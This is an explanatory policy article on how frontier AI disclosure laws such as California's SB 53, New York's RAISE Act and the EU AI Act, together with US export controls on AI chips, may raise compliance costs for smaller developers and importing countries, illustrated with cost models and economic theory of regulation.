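# Do frontier AI licensing and export controls raise costs for smaller developers and countries?

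## What are frontier licensing and export regimes, and what is a compliance floor?

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through rules on the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, and rules on the specialised chips used to train and run them. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law regulating the companies. The United States restricts exports of the chips, above all to keep large amounts of computing power away from Chinese companies.

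Both sets of rules are aimed at few targets, and the dispute is about how they affect everyone else, such as a start-up with a modest model, a university laboratory or a data centre in Malaysia. A frontier developer trains models near the current limit of capability, though each law sets its own threshold. A below-frontier developer has models, computing power or revenue that fall below that threshold. The term includes firms that adapt models trained by others.

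### Licences and weaker duties

The term "frontier licensing" is mostly wrong for the laws on developers, though people often use it. A licensing regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Registration only requires a company to give the authority its name and particulars. A disclosure duty requires it to publish information or hand it to officials, and an audit duty requires it to let an independent party check its conduct. A company may be penalised for breaching one of these weaker duties, but it does not have to wait for approval before it acts.

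California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a disclosure law. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. No official has to approve the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as "structured transparency". An earlier draft would have added audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the legislature dropped them.

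Illinois has since gone further. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. He also describes bills in the US Congress that would require evaluations before release and a way to suspend dangerous systems. Those bills come closest to licensing, but none has become law. Critics who warn that licensing will crush start-ups are therefore usually objecting to a duty to publish or report. The difference affects costs, because a licence applicant faces delay and uncertainty as well as paperwork.

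### How an export licence works

Export controls on chips are licensing in the strict sense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs most export licensing, administers a rulebook named the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* takes an exporter through the facts that decide whether a sale needs a licence:

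- Item. The exporter finds the product's entry on the Commerce Control List. The most powerful AI chips fall under the code 3A090.
- Destination. A chart of countries shows whether that kind of item needs a licence for the place where it will end up.
- End user. Some buyers are off limits, or need a licence, whatever the product.
- End use. Some purposes, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, require a licence even for goods that appear nowhere on the list.

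An exporter that needs a licence checks whether an exception covers the sale and, if none does, applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Approval depends partly on the review policy for that kind of sale. Officials weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review, but refuse by default under a presumption of denial. BIS can change the review policy without removing the licence requirement, as it did for some chips bound for China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

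The EAR also cover many goods that no American company made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign product is generally covered if controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. For some sensitive goods, any share is enough. Foreign direct product rules also cover goods with no American parts if the maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology or software.

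Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses American equipment to make an AI chip for a Brazilian buyer. For advanced chips the rule applies to every destination, so the sale comes under US regulations although neither party is American. The seller then has to work through the list above to find out whether the sale needs a licence, and that work costs something even if it doesn't need one.

US export controls on advanced chips depend on a company's ownership as well as its location. A restricted-country company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to such a company, even at an address in another country. A third country is one that neither imposes the control nor is its target. A Chinese-owned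 data centre in Malaysia, for example, is a restricted-country company in a third country.

Technology can also count as exported without leaving the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A laboratory that shows a controlled chip design to a visiting researcher from abroad may have made a deemed export. The EAR exclude most published software, as well as technology that arises from fundamental research the researchers intend to publish, but these exclusions don't cover physical chips.

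### FLOP, TPP and the lines in the law

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; multiplying 2.5 by 1.2 is one. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

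6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies different rules to a model. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, and the example model used about one-sixteenth of that. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the act's stricter class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the example model falls a little short of that too.

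An entity threshold is based on the developer instead of the model. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as writing and following a published safety framework, for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 is exempt from the framework requirement but must still publish the basic transparency report, a point that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) stresses. If a technology giant controls the start-up, the giant's revenue counts toward the threshold and the start-up loses the exemption.

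US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. It is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main control covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance relative to their area is also high enough, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025).

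In November 2026 BIS added a licensing threshold for whole data centres, set at 12,000,000 TPP of computing power provided to restricted-country companies. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A data-centre customer with a Chinese parent can therefore be much too small to fall under California's law but still large enough to trigger an American licence requirement.

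### Two ways to raise a floor

A compliance floor is the minimum an actor must do, spend or prove to operate, whether the requirement comes from a law, a supplier, a customer or an insurer. When supporters of regulation talk about "raising the floor", they tend to mean a higher safety standard for everyone, so that a careless developer cannot undercut a careful one. Critics tend to mean a higher cost of entry, which a large company can absorb but a small one may not survive.

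In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that reporting was uneven, and it concluded that the state needed mandatory, standardised reports. It also said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The exemption for these companies reflects a judgement about present risk, and the legislature added that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and may then need further legislation.

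One rule can raise the floor in both senses. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that under the November 2026 chip rule, a chip supplier must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. This check exposes disguised Chinese buyers, but it also requires honest small operators to trace who owns their customers.

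A spillover cost is a cost that a rule imposes on someone it was not aimed at. Private firms can pass on such costs, as well as the state. Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks to their decisions on data-centre loans, and Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts for new safety and reporting duties. These lawyers' recommendations don't show that lenders or model suppliers have acted on them, but they do show how the compliance floor could rise for firms not named in any statute. Some suppliers may also engage in over-compliance, which means refusing or burdening lawful business because the penalty for a mistake outweighs the profit. For example, a chip seller might turn away every small cloud firm in Singapore because one bad customer could cost it more than all of them bring in.

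### Who is below the frontier

Small model trainers build models from scratch but fall below the laws' thresholds for computing power or revenue. Other firms adapt somebody else's model, often an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On a plain reading of SB 53, a firm that lightly adapts a very large model is not a frontier developer. The law counts both the original training run and later changes when it measures a model's computing power, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the firm itself has used or intends to use.

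Export rules affect small chip designers through foundries, the contract manufacturers that make their chips. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry has had to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has a recognised status or the foundry can show otherwise. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot obtain one such status, "authorized", under the November rule.

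Small cloud providers rent out computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that this service fell outside the EAR. The November rule is therefore a real change for them. Universities have the research exclusions, but they also have foreign students and staff and need hardware.

The last group is states that import computing power. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced chips before November. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for recipients that have an American headquarters or parent. A Malaysian-owned data centre may therefore need a licence that its American-owned neighbour does not. The groups overlap, so a Brazilian university that trains models on imported chips belongs to three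 of them.

### The regimes at a glance

The table is current as of the start of December 2026. The November rule took effect on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and BIS is still taking public comments on it.

| Regime | Target | Trigger | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | In force since January 2026 | AGORA; Tam |
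| EU AI Act, stricter class of general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | In force | Article 51 of the act |
| US chip controls by destination | About 45 countries | Advanced chip bound for a listed country | In force; five countries added in November 2026 | Legal 500 |
| US chip controls by ownership | Restricted-country companies anywhere | Headquarters or ultimate parent | In force since November 2023 | Greenberg Traurig |
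| US data-centre rule | Restricted-country companies that rent computing power | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Interim final rule, in force | Morrison Foerster |
| US foundry rule | Foundries and chip packagers | Advanced chip from a designer without recognised status | In force; tightened in November 2026 | Morrison Foerster |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Chip buyers worldwide; holders of closed model weights | Country tier; 10^26 operations for weights | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 | Mondaq; Morrison Foerster |

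New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

### Three tests

A claim that these regimes burden smaller actors needs evidence that a firm or a third country did, spent or proved something it would not otherwise have had to. A law firm's warning of such a burden is not enough. A statutory exemption does not prove that smaller actors escape the burden, because suppliers and lenders can impose requirements that the legislature did not.

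Compliance costs should be judged relative to the resources of whoever pays them. A compliance officer's salary is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, but a firm with $2 million may have to give up an engineer to pay it. Months spent waiting for a licence should also be counted as part of the burden.

The remaining test is whether the regime achieves its purpose, because a spillover cost is easier to defend if it does. SB 53 is meant to provide better information about serious risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November chip rule is meant to stop restricted companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries, and to promote American technology abroad for legitimate business. A rule that kept Chinese companies out but drove Malaysian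 or Brazilian buyers to other suppliers would meet the first aim and undermine the second.

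## How can a rule aimed at a few actors raise costs for everyone else?

A rule aimed at larger developers can raise a start-up's costs even if the start-up falls below every threshold in the law. A compliance programme may cost a small firm nearly as much as it costs a large one. A regulated supplier may demand paperwork from all its customers, or decide that the small ones aren't worth the risk. Courts, insurers and buyers may come to expect every developer to meet the standards the law requires of the largest. A regulated company may also hold back a model or a chip that smaller firms had planned to build on.

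Each of these five channels raises costs only under certain conditions, and the same rules also lower some costs for small firms. In the worked examples below, amounts without a named source are illustrative.

### Fixed costs

Some compliance work costs about the same at a firm of any size. Somebody has to read the law, write a safety procedure, set up a way to report incidents and keep the records. If the programme costs F a year and the firm's revenue is R, the burden is the share F/R. For a programme that costs $2 million:

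| Yearly revenue (R) | Programme cost (F) | Share of revenue (F/R) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | $2 million | 0.01% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest firm's cost is 2,000 times the largest firm's. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from firms with more than $500 million in revenue, and at that level the cost in this example is 0.4 per cent of revenue. The smallest firm could still face the cost in the top row if a customer asks it for the same programme or a legislature drops the exemption.

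F may also be higher for the small firm. Writing about AI regulation in general, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts large firms, which can afford a compliance team, with smaller ones, which must pay outside consultants or spend time building the skills from scratch. For the EU AI Act, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system and up to 17 per cent of a system's total expense. For a firm with €10 million in revenue, €400,000 would be 4 per cent of revenue. Both figures are upper estimates for AI systems under the act, so they can't be used as estimates of the cost of a frontier law such as SB 53.

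Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a start-up can afford, because many start-ups run on investors' money. A firm with $10 million in revenue may have $200 million in the bank and spend $4 million a month. For that firm, the $2 million programme costs about as much as two weeks of normal spending. A two-month wait for a licence could cost more, because the firm would spend $8 million on salaries and rent while it had nothing new to sell.

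The burden on smaller developers is lighter if much of the cost grows with a firm's activity. Suppose a compliance programme costs $200,000 to run plus $180,000 for each model. A developer with ten models pays $2 million, while a developer with one model and $10 million in revenue pays $380,000, or 3.8 per cent of its revenue. Legislators can also set lighter duties for smaller firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that uniform obligations weigh more heavily on smaller firms, and it favours the approach in India's data protection act, which reserves the heaviest duties for the largest processors of data. SB 53 does much the same with a revenue threshold.

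### Supplier checks

A regulated seller often can't tell a forbidden customer from a permitted one without questioning both. Suppose the law makes a chip supplier responsible for who uses its chips. The supplier asks the data centre for evidence, and the data centre asks its tenants. A tenant with no link to China then has to document its owners to rent computing power, even though the law wasn't aimed at it.

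The number of customers who must answer questions depends on what the seller has to find out. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers of computing power to check their customers, much as banks do. They wanted a compute threshold, adjusted over time, that would capture high-risk frontier development and affect other developers as little as possible. Cloud companies already meter how much computing each customer buys, so they could apply much of such a threshold using billing records, without questioning a student who rents one chip.

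The November 2026 chip rule depends on who owns the customer, which a data centre can't tell from metered usage. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the data centre's checks must cover whether any customer has direct or indirect owners in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The supplier has to collect the results and be able to give them to BIS. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds questions about who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training a model for a restricted company.

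These questions can continue after the sale. Chips already in a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if the centre changes whom it serves, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already issued a rule that required buyers to screen their customers as a condition of some chip licences. The licence applicant also had to list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China and Russia, and a third-party laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

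A firm with a single owner may be able to answer a supplier's questions in an hour, but a start-up whose shareholders include several investment funds, each with its own investors, could take much longer. Answering costs less if every supplier accepts the same documents than if each insists on its own form. Some customers can avoid the questions by changing supplier. On National Law Review's reading, the November rule doesn't cover computing rented from a data centre inside the United States, so a Brazilian start-up could rent there instead if the price and the connection are good enough.

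### Over-compliance

Checks cost money, and they sometimes fail. A seller that cares only about profit will refuse an order when

c + p × L > m

where c is the cost of checking the buyer, p is the probability that the sale turns out to be a violation despite the checks, L is the penalty and m is the profit margin on the order. Take a chip seller with a 20 per cent margin that spends $60,000 on checking any new buyer. It sees a 0.5 per cent chance of a violation and expects a $20 million penalty if one occurs.

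| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Value of order | $10,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Margin (m) | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Checking cost (c) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected penalty (p × L) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Result | Gain of $1,840,000; seller accepts | Loss of $60,000; seller refuses |

The two buyers are equally likely to cause a violation. The seller refuses the small buyer because its order earns too little to cover costs that don't shrink with order size. In this example, the seller would turn away any order below $800,000. It could instead charge the small buyer an extra $60,000, which would raise the price of the buyer's chips by 12 per cent.

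If the penalty were proportional to the sale, at twice its value, the expected penalty on the small order would be $5,000 and the seller would accept it. But a chip company also fears bad publicity and the loss of its right to export, and neither risk is smaller for a small order. National Law Review points out that the November rule's presumption against the supplier applies even when a data centre is unable, rather than unwilling, to provide information about its customers. A small operator without a compliance department can therefore look as risky to a supplier as one with something to hide.

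Nvidia may have imposed a condition of this kind on its customers. The Financial Times reported in early November 2026 that it had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction through its sales and regional teams, without written notice, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reports that the condition applied only to future contracts and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes foreign cloud providers rushing to respond and quotes a prediction that the condition "will definitely hurt business".

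If the report is right, the condition would be hardest on some small providers. A provider that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100 chips to Chinese companies supplies about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the 12 million threshold in the November data-centre rule, but it would fail a 51 per cent test. A provider that rents 30,000 of its 100,000 chips to Chinese companies would pass the test while supplying them with about 50 times as much computing.

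However, this may not be over-compliance. National Law Review reports that BIS now reads a 2023 control as containing a 50 per cent test, and the small provider might fail that test too. Nvidia could have been following the law as it expected BIS to interpret it, about two weeks before BIS published the new rule. Showing over-compliance would require cases in which Nvidia refused business that both tests allowed.

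### Private adoption of the frontier standard

People who sue for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and courts can look beyond statutes to decide what was reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, an appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have received weather warnings. No statute required the radios and the industry had no general custom of fitting them, but the court thought them cheap and useful enough that a careful owner would have had them.

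A claimant could make a similar argument against an AI developer below the thresholds. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can see which tests they run. An injured customer might point to one of those tests and ask why a smaller developer skipped it. The developer could answer that a test that is reasonable for a company with $20 billion in revenue is not reasonable for one with $10 million, and that the legislature chose to exempt smaller developers. These are good answers, but the developer may still have to pay legal fees to defend itself.

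Insurers and customers can extend a statute's duties to developers it doesn't cover, even without a lawsuit. An insurer that knows little about AI may copy the duties into its questionnaire because that is cheaper than writing its own. A hospital's purchasing department might put the same duties into every AI contract, because it doesn't pay for the supplier's compliance and its staff could be blamed if they asked for less and something went wrong.

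A start-up that has trained a frontier model would lose its exemption from SB 53's heavier duties if a technology giant bought it, so investors who hope for such a sale may also want the safety framework in place early.

Private adoption is most likely where the buyer can't judge a model's safety for itself and the seller needs the buyer's business. It is less likely for a product with little connection to catastrophic risk, such as a tool that sorts invoices. So far this argument rests only on the incentives of courts and companies. An insurance policy or public tender that required an exempt developer to meet SB 53's framework duty would be much stronger evidence.

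### Lost inputs

Most small AI firms build on a larger company's product. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models the relationship between "upstream" providers of foundation models and the "downstream" firms that use them, and argues that the structure of the supply chain can significantly affect how well a policy works. That is a reason to consider downstream firms when judging a safety law, but the paper examines pro-competition policies and computing subsidies, and doesn't estimate what a safety law would cost those firms.

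A developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model might expect $3 million in benefits, such as publicity and easier hiring, and $5 million in legal costs from a new rule. It would then keep the model to itself, even if 1,000 small firms would each have saved $50,000 by using it. The developer would have collected none of that $50 million, so it ignores the loss. A developer that sells access to its model does count the part of its customers' benefit that it can charge for, so open-weight releases are more exposed to this problem.

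A downstream firm loses little if it can switch cheaply to a close substitute. Otherwise, its supplier has some power over it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on the economics of switching costs, in which a supplier can charge more to customers who would find it expensive to leave. A start-up that has built its product around one company's model might have to pay part of that company's compliance costs through higher prices.

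Controls can also restrict another input, manufacturing capacity. Holland & Knight expects the November foundry rule to immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that don't already have "approved" status.

It is often difficult to show that a rule caused the loss. A company may delay a model because it is unfinished or too expensive to run, but cite regulation because that sounds better. Sometimes the legislature wanted the delay. If a model would help people make weapons, firms that can't build on it still lose something, but that loss has to be weighed against the harm the delay prevents.

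### Regulation as a competitive weapon

The spillover costs described so far could all be accidents. Some economists argue that established companies seek regulation because it hurts their competitors.

The best-known explanation comes from George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry has reason to prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks competed with trains most directly.

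Stigler also described regulation that favoured small firms. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. He attributed this to small firms having more political influence than their share of the market would give them. SB 53's exemptions for smaller developers are more like those quotas than like the ban on new airlines.

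Stigler's evidence and theory both have weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report an innocent explanation for the truck limits: sparsely populated states tend to have long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They also note that the theory is hard to reconcile with the deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years later. ProMarket (2021) adds that industries have opposed new regulation too often for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation begins.

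Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when the strategy is profitable. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. If something raises the rivals' costs, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm profits at once, even if no rival goes out of business. A price war would cost the dominant firm money from the start in return for uncertain gains later. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a possible tool, because a standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

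The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost, at its original level of output. With straight-line supply and demand, the price rise is

Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer), s is how strongly the rivals' supply responds to price, and d is how strongly customers' demand responds. If a rule adds $6 a month to the rivals' cost per customer and s is twice d, the price rises by $4 a month. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $4 per customer. If customers would rather give up the product than pay more, d is large and the gain mostly disappears.

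The rivals in this example pay $6 more and recover only $4, but Salop and Scheffman point out that the higher price can in principle leave the small firms better off, for example if their average cost rises by much less than their marginal cost. Where barriers keep newcomers out, even a cost increase that falls equally on every firm can raise the whole industry's profits at customers' expense.

One difficulty in applying the theory of raising rivals' costs to AI laws is that a safety programme is mostly a fixed cost, which doesn't change what a firm spends to serve one more customer. A fixed cost raises prices only if it drives firms out or discourages new ones. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, though Salop and Scheffman did recognise that higher average costs could lead some small firms to exit and others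 never to enter.

The other difficulty is that a frontier law with a working exemption raises costs for the dominant firms and not for their smaller rivals. A large developer could still use such a law against those rivals if insurers and customers required every developer to meet the law's standards, or if a fixed threshold covered more firms over time.

Harm to a small rival would not be enough to confirm the theory. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed that courts ask whether the rivals' cost disadvantage is large enough to let the accused firm raise its price. For AI, a convincing case would need a record of a large developer seeking obligations that fall on smaller rivals, or opposing their exemption. It would also need to show that the rivals' costs rose by more than the large developer's, and that the large developer's margins or market share grew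 in a way that better products don't explain. It would also matter whether the part of the rule that hurts rivals has a good safety reason.

Lobbying for regulation proves little on its own, because a company that already spends heavily on safety may sincerely want everyone to do the same and also expect to profit if they do. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for paying little attention to rules that serve both an industry and the public.

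### Ways the same rules can lower costs

Exempt firms may gain an advantage over rivals that have to comply. If a rule adds $2 to a large developer's cost per customer and the developer raises its price by $1, an exempt competitor can also charge $1 more, or keep its price and win customers. This advantage can be large only if the burden on the large developer is large. A $2 million compliance programme at a company with $20 billion in revenue will hardly affect its prices or help exempt rivals. An exempt firm that adapts the large developer's model is a customer rather than a competitor, so it would pay the higher price.

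Shared standards and evaluators can reduce what each firm spends. Suppose a developer would pay $400,000 to design and run its own safety tests, while a shared set costs $1.2 million to design, plus $40,000 each time a developer uses it. If 30 developers split the design cost, each pays $80,000 in total. If only three do, each pays $440,000, so sharing saves money only with four or more developers. The saving depends on models being similar enough for the same tests to suit them. It also depends on honest evaluators, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites older economic work on how auditors can be captured.

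Costs fall further when a new duty uses procedures that firms already have. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument for an AI tax, since firms of every size already file tax returns and can hire an accountant. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* suggests that software could take over compliance work that people now do by hand. If the software becomes good and cheap, small firms could gain the most, because it would reduce their fixed compliance costs.

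A clear rule can also replace a vaguer threat of liability. For example, a developer with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $20 million lawsuit has an expected annual cost of $400,000. If spending $150,000 a year to meet a recognised standard cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, the total expected cost would fall to $250,000. But if courts gave no credit for meeting the standard, and the standard did nothing to prevent accidents, the total would rise to $550,000. Whether compliance counts as a defence therefore matters a good deal to a small developer.

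There is some evidence that chip companies want this kind of clarity. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its 2025 foundry rule as a response to public requests for additional due diligence procedures and a way to help foundries comply. The rule gave foundries clearer instructions but made things harder for chip designers without a recognised status.

Cloud providers have fared worse under unclear rules. BIS had advised them that they were free to rent out computing power. According to National Law Review, it now says the 2023 controls already prohibited some of this business with Chinese companies. A provider that relied on the old advice may have broken the law without knowing it. The new 12 million TPP threshold is demanding, but a provider can at least calculate whether a customer is above or below it.

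### What each channel should look like in practice

A fall in the number of small developers could have several of these explanations, or it could come from an ordinary shortage of investment. It is more useful to know who paid the added costs, when they began paying, and whether similar firms unaffected by the rule paid them too.

| Channel | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
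|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Small firms under the duty spend a larger share of revenue on it, and fewer new firms enter | Small firms meet the duty with a cheap standard package |
| Supplier checks | Customers with no duty of their own have to document their owners and uses soon after the rule begins | Suppliers question only customers who show signs of risk |
| Over-compliance | Sellers refuse lawful small orders and accept large ones of equal risk | Refusals follow the buyer's risk, whatever the size of the order |
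| Private adoption | Insurance policies, tenders or court rulings hold exempt firms to the frontier duty | Insurers, buyers and courts accept the legal exemption |
| Lost inputs | A company withholds a product only where the rule applies, and smaller firms pay more for a replacement | The delay is the same everywhere, or a close substitute costs no more |
| Competitive weapon | A large developer seeks duties on smaller rivals, then gains margin or market share | Large developers support exemptions, and exempt rivals grow |
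| Advantage to exempt firms | Customers move from regulated developers to exempt ones | Customers stay, or prefer developers that comply |
| Shared standards and evaluators | The price of an evaluation falls as more developers use it | Prices stay high, or each buyer demands a different test |
| Clear rules in place of liability | Premiums and legal costs fall for firms that meet the standard | Firms pay for compliance and their premiums don't change |

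## Which developers do frontier AI laws bind, and what does compliance cost?

Most frontier AI laws apply only to developers that have paid for a very large training run, and the American ones impose their most expensive requirements only on companies with high revenue or spending. The European Union's rules also cover smaller developers, because they have a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. There are few good estimates of the cost of compliance, and the most quoted ones come from rules on other kinds of AI.

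### From licences to disclosure

In 2023, several prominent proposals called for licences in the strict sense. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier developers, and suggested that governments could go further and require a licence to train or release a frontier model. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also said that new rules should leave room for smaller companies and open-source projects.

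That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that proposed an independent licensing body. Developers would have needed a license for sophisticated general-purpose models and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Many firms far from the frontier sell models for such high-risk uses.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, did not require a licence but still imposed demanding duties. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down and pay for annual audits. A firm that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on these duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Many investors and start-ups still opposed the bill, partly because they feared that the threat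 of liability would stop large developers from releasing open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but gave a nearly opposite reason, that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act retains the idea of licensing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The article mentions no revenue condition, so a start-up that exceeded the compute threshold would apparently face the same testing as OpenAI.

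### The state laws

SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, places extra requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. All frontier developers must provide a basic transparency report and report incidents. If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report dangers. The larger developers must also keep a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

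The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the larger developers. A start-up below the revenue threshold faces no such penalty for neglecting its duties, although an employee could sue it for retaliation. The duties are also light. The basic report covers details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, most of which a company would publish anyway to sell the model.

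New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same structure as California's law. The legislature first passed a version that covered developers based on how much they had spent on computing, but later amendments replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

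Illinois's SB 315 adds the independent audits that California dropped. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the bill's transparency requirements as the same as those in California and New York, and notes it applies only to the very largest developers. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, despite opposition from a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tam describes Connecticut's law as narrower, focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

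These laws overlap so much that a developer can probably write one framework and one release report for all of them. Complying with a second or third state's law adds cost mainly where that law differs, as with New York's shorter deadline.

### The European Union's lower line

The EU AI Act imposes at least some duties on far more developers. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

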